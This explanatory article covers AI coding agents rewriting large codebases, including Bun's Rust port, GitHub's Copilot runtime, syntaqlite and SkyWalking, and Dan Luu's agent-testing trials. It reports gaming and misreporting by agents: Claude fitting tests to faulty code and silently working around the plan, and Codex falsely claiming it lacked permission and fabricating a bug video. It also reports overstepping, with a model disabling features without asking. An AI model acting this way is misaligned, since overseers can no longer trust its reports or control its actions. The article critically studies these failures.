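Running so many tests in parallel caused problems because some deliberately use up every available network connection, write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes. Asking the agents to be careful was not enough, so Sumner used Linux's controls to limit the memory and processing power each test could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

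The agents next ran the suite on the team's test servers, which covered Linux, macOS and Windows on two types of processor each. In the first two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The whole suite passed on Linux a day and a half later, almost a day before it passed on Windows. Some platforms then started failing again as the agents made further changes. On 14 May a single version passed on all six combinations. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged the code.

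### The bug inside `debug_assert!`

By July, Bun's developers knew of 19 regressions from the port and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One was in the development server, which updates a web page while a programmer edits it. Without the error handling and the surrounding condition, the code looked roughly like this:

```
// Zig
assert(graph.insertStale(file) == expected);

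// Rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

The innermost part, `insertStale(file)`, adds a file to the server's record of files it may need to reload and returns the file's position in that record. The `==` compares this position with the expected one, and the outer `assert` stops the program if they don't match.

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function. The program has to work out the comparison before calling the function, so it always adds the file. In Rust, `debug_assert!` is a macro, which the compiler expands into other code. In a debug build, which developers use for testing, it expands into the same check as in Zig. In the release build that users get, the compiler removes everything inside the brackets, including the call that adds the file.

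The translation consequently worked in debug builds. In release builds, live updates failed for some projects that used React, a popular library for building web pages. To catch the bug, a test would have had to run a release build and reload a page in just the right circumstances. A safer translation puts the two jobs on separate lines:

```
let position = graph.insert_stale(file);
debug_assert!(position == expected);
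```

Another regression came from a temporary value that nobody replaced. An agent had set the block size in a list of long filenames to 64, where the Zig code used 2,048. This cut the maximum number of filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit. Those projects crashed, partly because of an old bug that the agents had copied from Zig. The Zig release builds for macOS and Linux could have written past the end of the list without warning, but Rust stopped the program.

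### What the port improved

Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. The clearest example is a memory leak in Bun's bundler. After bundling the same project 2,000 times, the Zig version was using 6,745 megabytes of memory, and the figure was still rising, while the Rust version levelled off at 609 megabytes. The team had tried to fix the leak in Zig but never felt confident enough to merge the change.

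Some of the 128 fixes came from the developers improving their leak-finding tools and continuing to work on the code after the merge, rather than from the translation itself. But the port made some of that work easier, which was much of the reason for doing it.

Bun also became about 2 to 5% faster in Sumner's benchmarks, partly because the compiler can now optimise the Rust and C++ parts together. The gain is small, but a literal translation could easily have made Bun slower. Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June and started 10% faster on Linux. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed any other change. Willison found the new version number and the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, so the port was in wide use by July.

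### Unsafe code and altered tests

heise reported two main criticisms soon after the merge. One was that Claude had used Rust's `unsafe` keyword far too often. The keyword marks a block in which the programmer can do things that the compiler can't check, such as using a memory address from a C library. If most of a program is in such blocks, moving it to Rust doesn't make it much safer.

By July, about 4% of Bun's Rust code was inside `unsafe` blocks, and 78% of those blocks were a single line. The compiler fully checks the rest of the Rust code. Bun will always need some unsafe code because it depends on several large C and C++ libraries. The 4% probably contains more than its share of the risk, because Bun's worst bugs tended to occur where two systems for managing memory meet, as the bug with the closing pipe did. Rust has greatly reduced the amount of code that Bun's developers have to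 check by hand, but it doesn't provide the complete protection that people sometimes associate with the language.

The other criticism was that the port passed some old tests only because somebody changed them. Sumner says the agents did not skip or delete any tests. Both can be true, since a changed test still exists and still runs.

One of Sumner's examples shows why a test might need to change. The test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because the old version would run out of stack memory. The Rust version used less stack memory, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. The test was out of date because the program had improved. Sumner doesn't say how the team resolved the failure, but nesting the file more deeply would have been reasonable.

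One change being reasonable doesn't mean the others were, though. Settling the criticism requires reading the changed tests, which are public, rather than counting how many tests pass.

Anthropic had a worse version of this problem when it used Claude to port part of its own API, the service through which other programs use its models, from Python to Rust. menow.fr's *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API* describes the company's account of 25 November 2026. In April the new version passed about 98% of its tests, but when engineers compared it with the old one on real traffic, the two matched on only about a quarter of inputs. The engineers also found more than 100 places where the ported tests were less strict than the originals.

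Bun was better protected against this because its tests were already in a language that didn't need translating. For projects that do have to translate their tests, Anthropic's guide recommends running them on the old program, where they should pass, and on a deliberately broken one, where they should fail.

### Fourteen weeks to a stable release

The merged code did not go straight into a stable release. In the following weeks the team went through 11 rounds of automated security review. It also set up continuous fuzzing of the parts of Bun that read code and data files. By July the fuzzers had run those parts 100 billion times, which led to about 15 pull requests.

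Sumner first announced version 1.4 for 7 July, then postponed it repeatedly. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen lists the missed dates and calls the wait the longest gap between stable releases since 2022. He had moved all his development to Bun and was also worried about how the team now worked. Bun was receiving more code than anyone can read closely. In one month, an automated account called robobun made 15,800 commits (saved changes to the code), compared with 790 by Sumner, and the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests.

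Version 1.4 came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. In *Bun 1.4*, Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) report more than 2,900 fixed issues since version 1.3, many new features, and 1,517 more passing tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. The new features probably explain some of the delay. The report also gives much larger performance gains than Sumner had measured in July, with Bun starting twice as fast on Linux. Some of the improvement came from work on how Bun allocates memory rather than from the port.

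Bun has remained based on the Rust version since then. Version 1.4.3, released on 10 October, fixed another 166 issues, according to *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026). It also added a tool that checks TypeScript code for errors, ported from an existing checker written in Go. The port did not end in the failed release that the title of Piirainen's article seemed to predict, though his complaints about broken promises were fair.

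### GitHub's port of the Copilot runtime

GitHub completed a port of similar size in a very different way. The Copilot runtime, the harness behind GitHub's coding agent, was a TypeScript program that needed Node.js to run. GitHub wanted applications written in any of six languages to be able to load the runtime directly, which is much easier with Rust.

*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite that produced 800,000 lines of production Rust. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, led the project. He says that GitHub could not have afforded such a rewrite before agents, and estimates that it would once have taken a whole team "a year or two" (quoted in Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*).

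Sumner had replaced all of Bun at once, but Toub replaced GitHub's Copilot runtime one component at a time. Each component had its own pull request and went straight into the main branch. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests over about 14.5 weeks. The remaining TypeScript could call the new Rust code through a standard interface called N-API, so the runtime kept working while it was split between the two languages. GitHub released 135 versions during the port, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

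This approach needs the temporary connecting code that Sumner wanted to avoid, but real users try each component soon after the agents write it, and a fault is likely to be in a recent change. Bun's developers had to search a million changed lines for the causes of their regressions.

The two projects took almost the same time to release their new code. Bun took about 15.5 weeks from the first day of the port to a stable release, and GitHub took 14.5 weeks, releasing its code all along. This comparison is rough, because Bun 1.4 contained a lot of other work and Claude Code was using the port after little more than six weeks. Sumner's method seems far faster if his 11 days are compared with GitHub's 14.5 weeks, but the 11 days don't include the time to a stable release.

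GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the changes and built the connections to other languages. Jovanović adds that no human read all 800,000 lines, which is easy to believe because the project averaged more than 6,000 lines per pull request and nearly two pull requests every working day.

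In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime ran 3 to 6 times faster as a separate program and 6 to 21 times faster when another application loaded it directly. In early October, applications still had to opt in to direct loading. These gains are much larger than Bun's, but Bun was already written in a fast compiled language, while GitHub was moving from a slower language.

### The falling cost of rewriting software

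In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky argued in an essay that companies should never rewrite a program from scratch. His main example was Netscape, whose web browser lost its market while the company was rewriting it. A rewrite used to take years, during which users got almost nothing new. The old program also kept changing, so the new one was always behind.

The cost of writing the code has since fallen sharply. GitHub spent about $120,000 on tokens, or 15 cents a line of Rust. Bun's port cost about 21 cents a line, and Carlini's compiler 20. Anthropic says that porting a million lines used to cost $3 million to $4 million, or $3 to $4 a line. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells the cheaper method, and the new figures leave out the engineers' time. Toub spent about three weeks on the port, and his colleagues spent more time reviewing it. Even so, the engineers' time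 would have to cost many times more to close the gap between the old and new figures.

More companies are attempting rewrites they would once have put off. Engineer's Codex lists recent ones at Shopify, X and Discord, though not all of these accounts include how much of the work agents did. Smaller teams are doing rewrites too. Danjou, in *i shipped rust i cant write rust*, describes moving a command-line tool from Python to Rust so that it would start faster and other programs could reuse its core.

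Choosing a programming language used to commit a project to it permanently. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, argues that if a project like Bun can change languages in a week or two, it can change again, and even "Rust is expendable".

That may be true of writing the code, but checking it has not become faster at the same rate. Claude wrote the first version of the core of Anthropic's new API in about a week, and engineers then spent months making sure it behaved like the old one. The model's answers vary between runs, so instead of sending the same question to both versions, the engineers ran the model once, fed its output through both and compared how each handled it.

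Before these ports, Microsoft had advertised a job with the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". Measured in lines, Sumner beat that target by more than two weeks. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines in months, but he was thinking of old systems in places like governments and banks. Gergely says that a port like Bun's requires an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely thorough test suite, and many old systems have neither.

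A port is sometimes possible without an existing test suite. Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, used agents to turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He had no test suite that would work on both versions, so Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic tasks on each and compared the results. Claude then wrote a larger set of tests and ran it four nights in a row, fixing whatever failed. Krieger threw away the first two complete translations and kept the third. Seven tasks would be a very weak check for a system that pays pensions, but this was an internal tool whose users could report faults directly to its developers.

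## Who makes the design decisions: syntaqlite and Apache SkyWalking

Bun and the Copilot runtime already had designs when their ports began, and the agents mostly had to preserve them. A new program needs someone to design it, and two accounts from the spring of 2026 show how much depends on who makes the design decisions. Lalit Maganti, an engineer at Google, built the database tool syntaqlite twice, first leaving the design to an agent and then making every decision personally. Wu Sheng led a rewrite of the internals of Apache SkyWalking, a mature monitoring program. The rewrite was supposed to leave everything users depend on unchanged.

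Design here means deciding what parts a program has, what each part does and how they fit together. Implementation means writing the code for those parts. The two overlap, since even a short function involves some choices about structure. The programmer Jorge Manrubia says you can't really separate design from implementation within a piece of code, but he treats high-level design, such as that of subsystems and interfaces, as a different skill.

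### Eight years of putting it off

SQLite is a database that programs can include in their own code and that people query in the language SQL. At Google, Maganti maintains an extended version of SQLite's language for analysing performance data. Teams there have about 100,000 lines of it and wanted tools such as a formatter to tidy the layout and a checker to find mistakes. Maganti explains in *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI* that the existing open-source tools were too unreliable, slow or inflexible to adapt.

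All these tools depend on a parser, which turns the text of a query into a tree. For `SELECT name FROM users WHERE age > 30`, the tree would have separate branches for the column, the table and the condition. If the parser gets a query wrong, the formatter and the checker will too.

SQLite has no formal specification of how to parse its language, and its own parser never builds a parse tree. Maganti decided that the only reasonable approach was to extract and adapt the relevant parts of SQLite's very dense C source code. The language has more than 400 grammar rules, and each needs its own description of the matching part of the tree. The project was hard and tedious, so Maganti put it off for eight years. It then took about 250 hours over three months, during evenings, weekends and holidays.

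### The version Maganti threw away

In January 2026, when Anthropic's newest model was Claude Opus 4.5, Maganti tried to have Claude Code build all of syntaqlite on a £200-a-month subscription. He acted as a "semi-technical manager" and left almost all the design and all the implementation to the agent.

By the end of the month the program worked. It had a parser, a formatter and more than 500 tests, handled both SQLite's language and Google's extended version, and came with a web page where people could try it. But when Maganti read the code closely in late January, large parts of the system for extracting SQLite's source made no sense. Functions were in unrelated files, and some files had grown to several thousand lines. Maganti thought the code was too fragile to support the planned features and threw it away.

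For the second version, written mostly in Rust, Maganti made all the decisions, worked out the design before asking the agent for code, and reviewed every change. Automatic checks caught some of the agent's mistakes. After each large batch of code, Maganti looked for anything ugly and had the agent restructure it. The core was ready by the end of February, and version 0.1 came out in mid-March.

The comparison strongly favours the second method, but it isn't controlled. By February, Maganti understood the problem much better, had hundreds of tests to reuse and had switched to a more suitable language. Anthropic also released Opus 4.6 that month. The January version had some value too, because it showed that extracting SQLite's parser could work.

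Modern Descartes' *Strategies and Tactics for working with Coding Agents* (2025) similarly recommends writing a program's information architecture by hand. Its author built a chemistry tutoring program in which Claude wrote 98% of the lines, but preferred to say that AI generated 250% of the program and that the human added 2% and deleted 152%.

### Three situations

Maganti found that the agent's usefulness depended on how well the engineer understood the work.

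The agent was excellent at work Maganti already knew deeply, such as the grammar rules. Maganti knew exactly what each rule should produce and could review the agent's output in a minute or two. If that was the time per rule, reviewing 400 rules would take at most about 13 hours, a small part of the project.

The agent was also good at work that Maganti could describe but had never done, though this needed more care. Maganti wanted the formatter to lay out queries neatly but had never heard of Wadler-Lindig pretty printing, a standard method. The method divides the text into nested groups and marks where each group may break into separate lines. It starts with the outermost group and keeps it on one line if it fits. Otherwise it breaks that group and tries the groups inside it the same way.

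With a limit of 80 characters, the query `SELECT name, email FROM users WHERE age > 30` stays on one line. With a limit of 30, the outer group breaks but the list of columns still fits:

```
SELECT name, email
FROM users
WHERE age > 30
```

With a limit of 15, the list of columns has to break as well:

```
SELECT
  name,
  email
FROM users
WHERE age > 30
```

The agent explained the method, answered questions about why it worked and pointed to the original papers. Maganti thinks this replaced a day or two of reading. Users can also see whether a formatter's layouts are sensible, so they can supervise an agent more easily while still learning the method.

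The agent did worst where Maganti didn't yet know what the result should be. The main example was the program's architecture. Maganti spent weeks pursuing designs the agent suggested that seemed promising at first but later failed, and now wonders whether thinking without AI would have been quicker. An engineer who doesn't yet know what the result should be can't describe the goal precisely or recognise a bad answer quickly.

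### Why the public interface went badly

Maganti found that the agent also struggled with tasks that had no objectively checkable answer, even when the problem was understood. This was clearest in syntaqlite's public interface, the set of functions that other programmers call to use it.

Suppose one version of the interface returns every error in a query and another stops at the first. An agent can write passing tests for either. But an editor that underlines mistakes as people type needs the full list, and only someone thinking about that use will see that the second version is a poor choice. Similarly, a test can confirm that a function returns the right value, but not that programmers will understand its name or find the function where they expect it.

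Maganti spent several days in early March doing nothing but repairing the interface by hand. The agent had made mistakes that Maganti thought any experienced engineer would have avoided by instinct. The grammar rules were easier because Maganti understood them and could tell whether each answer was right.

The agent wrote conventional code that was easy to read and often better documented than Maganti's own, which suited most of the program. But the parser's architecture and the system for extracting SQLite's code needed unusual solutions, and the agent kept trying to make them more conventional. Maganti designed those parts in depth and often wrote their code too.

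### Losing track of the code

Several times during the project, Maganti remembered the overall architecture but no longer knew what particular functions did or which ones called each other. When something unexpected broke, Maganti didn't know where to start. Instructing the agent also became harder, because an engineer who doesn't know the code can't name the class to change and has to describe what it does and hope that the agent finds it.

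Maganti thinks programmers forget code faster when an agent writes it than when they write it themselves, because typing code helps them remember it. He largely solved the problem by reading each piece as soon as the agent finished it and asking how it could have been done differently. This review reduces the time saved by using an agent.

Maganti also kept postponing difficult design decisions because the agent made it seem easy to restructure the program later. Meanwhile the code stayed confusing, which made it harder to think clearly about those decisions. Maganti believes that making them earlier would have led to the right architecture much sooner.

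The 500 tests in the January version were also falsely reassuring. Several times Maganti thought of a new test case and realised that the design of a whole component was wrong. The existing tests covered only situations that Maganti or the agent had already thought of.

Working with the agent could also be compulsive. Maganti stayed up late to try one more prompt, even on tasks the agent was clearly bad at. When tired, Maganti wrote vaguer prompts and got worse results, which led to more attempts.

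But Maganti is sure that syntaqlite would not exist without AI. Having a rough version to criticise made it much easier to start, and with the agent, many less urgent features took little enough work to include in the first release, such as extensions for code editors, a version for Python programmers and a documentation site. Maganti had a basic extension for one editor working within an hour, whereas just learning how to write one would normally have taken a day or two.

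### Replacing SkyWalking's rule engine

Apache SkyWalking collects measurements and logs from running software so that operators can find faults. It is nine years old and has hundreds of production deployments, and its users have built dashboards, alerts and scripts around it. Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* describes how Wu used agents to replace part of SkyWalking.

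SkyWalking processes its data according to short rules written in several small languages. One rule for measurements is `instance_jvm_cpu.sum(['service', 'instance'])`, which takes readings of processor use and adds together those from the same copy of the same service. Three of the languages relied on Groovy, a general scripting language, to run their rules. Wu wanted SkyWalking to translate each rule directly into Java code when it starts. Slightly simplified, the rule above becomes:

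```
sf = samples.getOrDefault("instance_jvm_cpu", EMPTY);
sf = sf.sum(new String[]{"service", "instance"});
return sf;
```

The first line finds the readings, or uses an empty set if there are none, and the second adds them up. Each time the rule ran, Groovy went through at least four layers of code to look up `instance_jvm_cpu`. It often didn't catch a misspelled name until real data reached the rule, whereas the new engine checks the rules when the program starts.

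The project changed about 77,000 lines in ten major pull requests over about five weeks. Wu estimates that the work would normally have taken a senior engineer five to eight months, which would make it roughly four to seven times faster with agents. Again, nobody did the work by hand for comparison. The line count also overstates the project's size. The main pull request, wu-sheng's *Replace Groovy DSL runtime with ANTLR4 + Javassist*, added 40,436 lines, but most were test data, version changes and generated code.

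### A plan, a comparison and three kinds of agent

Before any agent wrote code, Wu decided that the internals could change completely but the languages, configuration settings and measurement names had to stay the same. Setting these limits required knowing how people used SkyWalking, much of which an agent could not learn from the code.

Wu then used Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent reads the existing code and proposes an approach before editing anything. Plan mode was good at finding details that Wu would otherwise have had to look up. It didn't supply the design principles, so Wu stated those at the start and corrected the plan until it followed them.

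Wu's first design, set out in a 1,025-line plan, was a translator that would turn every Groovy rule into a Java file when developers built SkyWalking. A related project already had a working version. On 1 March, Wu replaced the plan with a different design in a commit co-authored by Claude Opus 4.6, *Replace groovy-replacement-plan.md with dsl-compiler-design.md covering all four DSL compilers* (Wu, 2026). The new design copied the structure of SkyWalking's fourth language, which had never used Groovy, so all four languages now worked in the same way.

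Apache SkyWalking's *How AI Changed the Economics of Architecture* (2026) presents easier prototyping as the main benefit of using agents. An architect can build several designs, run them and discard the weak ones, where previously the team might have been able to build only the easiest. Maganti found that the ease of making changes encouraged postponing decisions. The two experiences are compatible because Wu used prototypes to choose between designs and then committed to one, while Maganti spent much of January adding to a program whose design nobody had chosen.

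Wu tested the new engine by comparing it with the old one. A test program took each rule from SkyWalking's configuration files, ran it through both engines with the same data and compared the results field by field. This covered about 1,290 rules, though the program skipped one log script because it needed a special type of data. Every pull request also had to pass tests that started the whole server with a real storage system.

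Once these checks were ready, Claude wrote most of the code. Google's Gemini reviewed every major pull request, mainly for faults that appear when several tasks run at once. It could also trace step by step how the code handled particular data. Codex handled small, well-defined tasks and reviewed the tests, which was useful because Claude sometimes set a test's expected result to whatever its faulty code produced.

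### When Claude drifted from the plan

When Claude discovered something that conflicted with the plan, it often worked around the obstacle without mentioning it, and the workaround could violate the design. Wu learned to watch for this, and regularly pressed Escape to stop the agent, revised the plan and started again.

Claude also sometimes changed the code in unreasonable ways just to pass the tests. The outputs were correct, but the code relied on a trick for the particular case or ignored how the rest of SkyWalking worked. The tests compared only the results, so Wu had to read the code to find these problems. Left alone, Claude could keep adding workarounds to a bad design, each making the program look more finished.

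A computer scientist at New York University saw similar behaviour on a smaller project, mostly using Claude Opus 4.5. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* describes how Claude tried to analyse a specialised programming language by matching patterns in the text, which can't reliably distinguish a variable from a theorem. When this failed, Claude added rules of thumb, such as treating any word of fewer than three characters as a variable. It sometimes found the underlying cause of a bug but chose a smaller fix because the proper one was too much work. Claude implemented a better approach efficiently once the researcher outlined it, but usually didn't come up with the design itself.

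### What the comparison missed

SkyWalking released the new engine in version 10.4.0 on 1 April, according to Apache SkyWalking (2026). The engine ran rules for measurements about 6.8 times faster than Groovy, and rules for logs about 2.8 times faster. A new queue system, part of the same project, reduced the number of threads (tasks running in parallel) from 36 to 15 on an eight-core machine, according to Apache SkyWalking's *10.4.0* release notes.

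Wu had promised in the design document that the languages would be "100% unchanged", but version 10.4.0 removed two kinds of block from the language for logs. Users whose own scripts contained these blocks had to rewrite them. Scripts also now needed an explicit instruction to save their data. The release notes explain how to make the changes, so these look like deliberate decisions by the developers rather than mistakes by an agent.

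Other differences were accidental. In Groovy, `name ?: "unknown"` gives "unknown" if the name is missing or empty, but the new engine did this only if the name was missing. In some log rules, the new engine also joined two numbers as text, so 2 + 3 gave 23. SkyWalking fixed both in version 11.0.0. The comparison had run only the rules that came with SkyWalking, and it could easily miss a feature that none of them used or a value that the test data didn't contain.

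A more serious fault affected rates, such as the number of bytes a server receives per second. To calculate a rate, the engine stores earlier readings of a counter and subtracts them from the current reading. It originally stored them under the name of the rule's result, which mixed up different counters in the same rule. The developers then stored them under the counter's own name, but this meant that two rules reading different parts of the same counter could share one set of readings.

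For example, suppose one rule calculates new bytes received from a total of 5,000, and another calculates new bytes sent from a total of 2,000. If the first rule subtracts the second rule's total from its own, it reports 3,000 new bytes even though no data has arrived. This mix-up affected about 25 of SkyWalking's own rules. One idle server seemed to be clearing its memory about 9,000 times a minute, and some network rates were negative.

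Apache SkyWalking's *11.1.0* release notes describe the final repair, which stores readings under both names. They add that a comparison of the whole rule set could not have caught the fault, because it cleared the stored readings before each rule and so removed the conditions that trigger the fault. The notes don't establish whether Groovy had the same problem or whether an agent wrote the faulty code, so the rewrite may not have introduced it.

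By then, the new engine was no longer being compared with the old Groovy one. Apache SkyWalking's commit log shows that Wu replaced the comparison with tests of the new engine alone soon after version 10.4.0. Keeping the old engine forever would have been a burden, but a few months of real use would probably have revealed more rules worth comparing.

### Who held the design in each project

| | syntaqlite, January | syntaqlite, February–March | SkyWalking |
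|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the design | Mostly the agent | Maganti | Wu |
| Who reviewed the code | Maganti, at the end of the month | Maganti, after every change | Wu, with help from Gemini and Codex |
| Main checks | More than 500 tests | Close review and automatic checks | The old engine and tests of the whole server |
| Result | Worked, but Maganti discarded it | Released in mid-March | Released on 1 April, with some faults found later |

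Wu had a much easier design problem than Maganti. SkyWalking already had users, a general architecture and a fourth language whose engine was a good model for the others. Maganti had to decide on syntaqlite's main parts and public interface with nothing similar to copy.

Only syntaqlite gives direct evidence of what happens when an agent makes the design decisions. Wu says that no AI could have planned the SkyWalking changes without an expert's knowledge of the system, but nobody tested this. The regular interruptions support the narrower claim that Claude could not be trusted to follow a plan of this size by itself in early 2026.

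Other experts describe the same division of work. Willison quotes Graham Dumpleton, an experienced Python developer, who had an AI assistant write every line of a new library called wrapture. Dumpleton already knew what the library needed to be and says the AI was not "the source of the design".

### Will stronger models take over design?

Maganti concludes that AI is very useful for implementation but "a dangerous substitute for design". Willison (2026) saw this weakness as the key idea in Maganti's account. It fits Lattner's view that design becomes more important as code gets easier to write. In *Are Coding Agents Great Programmers?*, jiahanxie353 likewise argues that AI can write code but can't yet design software, because design is mainly about managing complexity.

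Elezea's *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI* (2026) agrees with Maganti about current models but doubts that the assessment will hold beyond 2026. That doubt deserves to be taken seriously, because Carlini's agents had already laid out a compiler's architecture with very little guidance. Models may, however, take over such conventional designs well before unusual ones like syntaqlite's parser. The New York University researcher also thought better training data or training signals might be enough to teach models this kind of reasoning.

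Better reasoning would not give an agent all the information it lacks, though. Wu needed to know which parts of SkyWalking people relied on, and Maganti knew from experience how it felt to use an interface and why earlier designs had failed. A team can write some of this down for an agent, but Maganti points out that this takes a lot of work and that a person still has to check whether the documents capture what matters. Some decisions also depend partly on what the owners want. A model could predict which users would have to rewrite their scripts, but the developers would still have to decide whether a cleaner language was worth the trouble.

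Accounts of using Claude Fable 5 give some evidence about stronger models. In July, Anthropic published an interview with Yoav Orlev of Base44, a company that lets people build applications by describing them. Orlev considers Fable 5 the first model that reasons about software like a senior engineer, though this is a customer's opinion published on the seller's website. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* is more cautious. Its author starts almost every session by exploring ideas with Claude, which often finds valuable approaches the author would have missed but sometimes misses the larger picture.

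In Kilo's *SOTA Models Should Learn to KISS (Fable 5 Experiment)*, Fable 5 built a general, scalable solution before considering the smallest change that would meet the requirements. This is the opposite of the small patches that frustrated the New York University researcher. Kilo's writer warns against generalizing from one simple example, but Anthropic had already said that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could add unnecessary structure. Whether a small patch or a general solution is better often depends on what the owner plans to do next, so a model can wrongly choose either one.

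In an account from the autumn, a team quoted by Willison asked a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, to apply the fixes from a security review, and everything stopped working. The model had turned off the insecure features to make them safe and left notes to turn them on again after the security work. Temporarily disabling a dangerous feature can be sensible, but somebody responsible for the product would normally ask before disabling all of them.

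None of these accounts repeats Maganti's experiment with a newer model. A good test would be to have such a model build syntaqlite from the same vague starting point, then see whether an engineer could still understand and extend the code several months later.

Agents already make many design decisions because developers leave them open. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* examined 810 tool choices Fable made across four types of project. When a developer asks only for caching (keeping copies of data for faster access), the agent has to either use an existing product or write its own code. Fable chose outside products less often than earlier models did, and more often wrote the feature itself. The developer then has more code to maintain, and may not have noticed that there was a choice.

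## Testing and debugging with agents: Dan Luu's trials

Maganti and Wu found many of their agents' mistakes by reading the code. Dan Luu, a programmer who spent a decade at a company that designed processors, thinks thorough testing can replace most of that reading. He thinks this even though he caught an agent faking a video of a bug.

### The fabricated video

In mid-2025 Luu was trying to find which change had introduced a bug in a user interface. The feature had no tests, so Luu gave Codex two dates and asked it to find the change between them. Codex first named a change made after the second date, which couldn't be right. After more corrections and wrong answers, it named one that looked plausible. When Luu asked it to prove or disprove this, Codex reported that it had written a test and confirmed the answer.

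Luu then asked for a video of the bug in the complete program. Codex falsely claimed that it didn't have permission to make one and offered a video from a simpler browser set-up instead. That video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Repeating the steps by hand showed that the video was fake. Codex had built an artificial environment that made the bug seem to appear at the right moment. All the evidence up to that point had come from things Codex had built itself.

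Agents still often gave wrong explanations in 2026. Luu asked agents when a bug had first appeared, and they were completely wrong about half the time, even after several rounds of independent analysis. Making them run code to check their explanations eliminated most of the wrong answers. This worked better than having agents check each other's reasoning, and doing both seemed to work best.

### Poor tests, cheap testing

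Luu thinks agents are bad at testing but make thorough testing much less work. Em Chu, a compiler engineer quoted by Luu, describes the tests agents usually write as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Luu found that the programmers who praise these tests had hardly tested their code before, so even weak tests are a big improvement for them.

Luu prefers to test by fuzzing, the method Regehr used on Claude's compiler. On most projects, a fuzzer written by an agent finds real and often serious bugs within minutes, although it misses basic cases that a person would cover even in a hurry. In Luu's experience, fuzzing also finds more bugs than asking a model to look for them, with fewer false reports. The programmer Dennis Snell tried a similar approach with a colleague and found bugs in their own code, the three biggest browsers and the HTML specification.

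In September 2026 Luu tested whether naming a good technique in the prompt is enough. GPT-5.6 Sol had to implement the compression format Zstd in Rust, and hidden tests checked the result. In one prompt Luu gave no advice about testing. In others he asked for fuzzing, for test-driven development (writing tests before the code they check), or for a particular testing library or proof tool. He tried 26 prompts and four longer sets of instructions, and ran each one 80 times at each of two effort settings, for a total of about 4,800 runs.

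The prompt without any advice did better than average. "Make no mistakes", which Luu included as a joke, scored slightly higher, probably by chance. Most agents wrote their usual tests and used the requested technique only superficially. When Luu asked for fuzzing, they mostly fed the program random bytes. Compressed Zstd data starts with a fixed four-byte code, so nearly all random inputs fail the first check and never reach the difficult parts of the program. Only 10 of the 160 fuzzing runs generated properly structured random inputs, and half of those found real bugs.

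Some tests could not have caught the bug they were meant for. Zstd stores some of its data in reverse order, and agents often got the direction wrong. They then tested the code with data that is the same in both directions, such as 1, 2, 1, so the tests passed either way. Maganti's tests had missed cases that nobody thought of, but one agent here had listed this part of the format as risky and still tested it with such data.

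Proof tools didn't help much either. One step in Zstd adds 32,512 to a number made from two bytes, and many agents used a bitwise OR instead. Both operations give 32,517 when the bytes represent 5, but when they represent 256, addition correctly gives 32,768 and the OR gives 32,512. Some agents proved facts related to this calculation and still wrote the faulty version.

Five short instructions that Luu wrote in about two minutes got the highest score. They told agents to think about likely mistakes before starting and to prefer asymmetric examples. But the agents ignored some of this advice, and Luu warns against reading much into the exact order of the results.

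Readers on Hacker News raised some good objections. One pointed out that Luu doesn't describe how the agents structured the code, which strongly affects how easy it is to test. Another asked about mutation testing, which puts deliberate faults into a program to see whether the tests catch them. Luu had only asked for this in the prompt, which an agent can ignore, and the reader wondered why he didn't enforce it by making the build fail automatically if too many faults got through.

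The trial therefore shows that a brief instruction isn't enough, but not what agents can do in a well-designed system. Luu says that looking at an agent's first attempt and typing a few more sentences often improves the tests quickly. He bases this on experience with other projects, and the trial didn't measure it.

### A chip company without code review

Luu's ideas about testing come from Centaur, a small company that designed processors compatible with Intel's. When Luu left in 2013, it had about 20 designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 machines that ran tests continuously. About 80% of the machines generated and ran new random tests. The others reran tests that had found bugs. Running all the old tests took three months, so designers ran a ten-minute selection before submitting a change.

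Centaur had almost no hand-written tests, and nobody reviewed a change unless its author wanted help with something tricky. Luu says the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. As an experiment, a group of engineers once read all the code and found only a few bugs.

Most software companies run the same tests on every change. Luu considers this very inefficient, because a thousand different tests are more likely to find a new bug than one test run a thousand times. However, Luu estimates that Centaur's approach to testing took 55% of the company's effort.

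This experience makes Luu comfortable shipping code that nobody has reviewed. A person using agents can produce more code than ten people can read. Luu thinks many companies that call skipping review too risky already ship perhaps a thousand times as many bugs per person as Centaur, despite relying on review.

When agents make hundreds of changes a day, anything the tests don't protect gets worse quickly, so Luu doesn't suggest leaving them to work without checks. Luu has not found a way for agents to keep improving a test system without outside feedback, which could come from an expert or from releasing a change to a few users and watching for problems. At work, Luu built a system that turns customers' support requests into bug fixes and tries to add a test for each bug. People still review every fix, so the system's good record is not evidence that fixes can ship without review.

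### Does someone have to understand the code?

Some companies no longer read their code. The software company StrongDM bars humans from writing or reviewing it, according to a talk published by AI Engineer (2026). SQLite's developers, by contrast, do not accept code from agents. Under their policy, which Willison quotes, they may look at a good outside proposal but then rewrite the change themselves.

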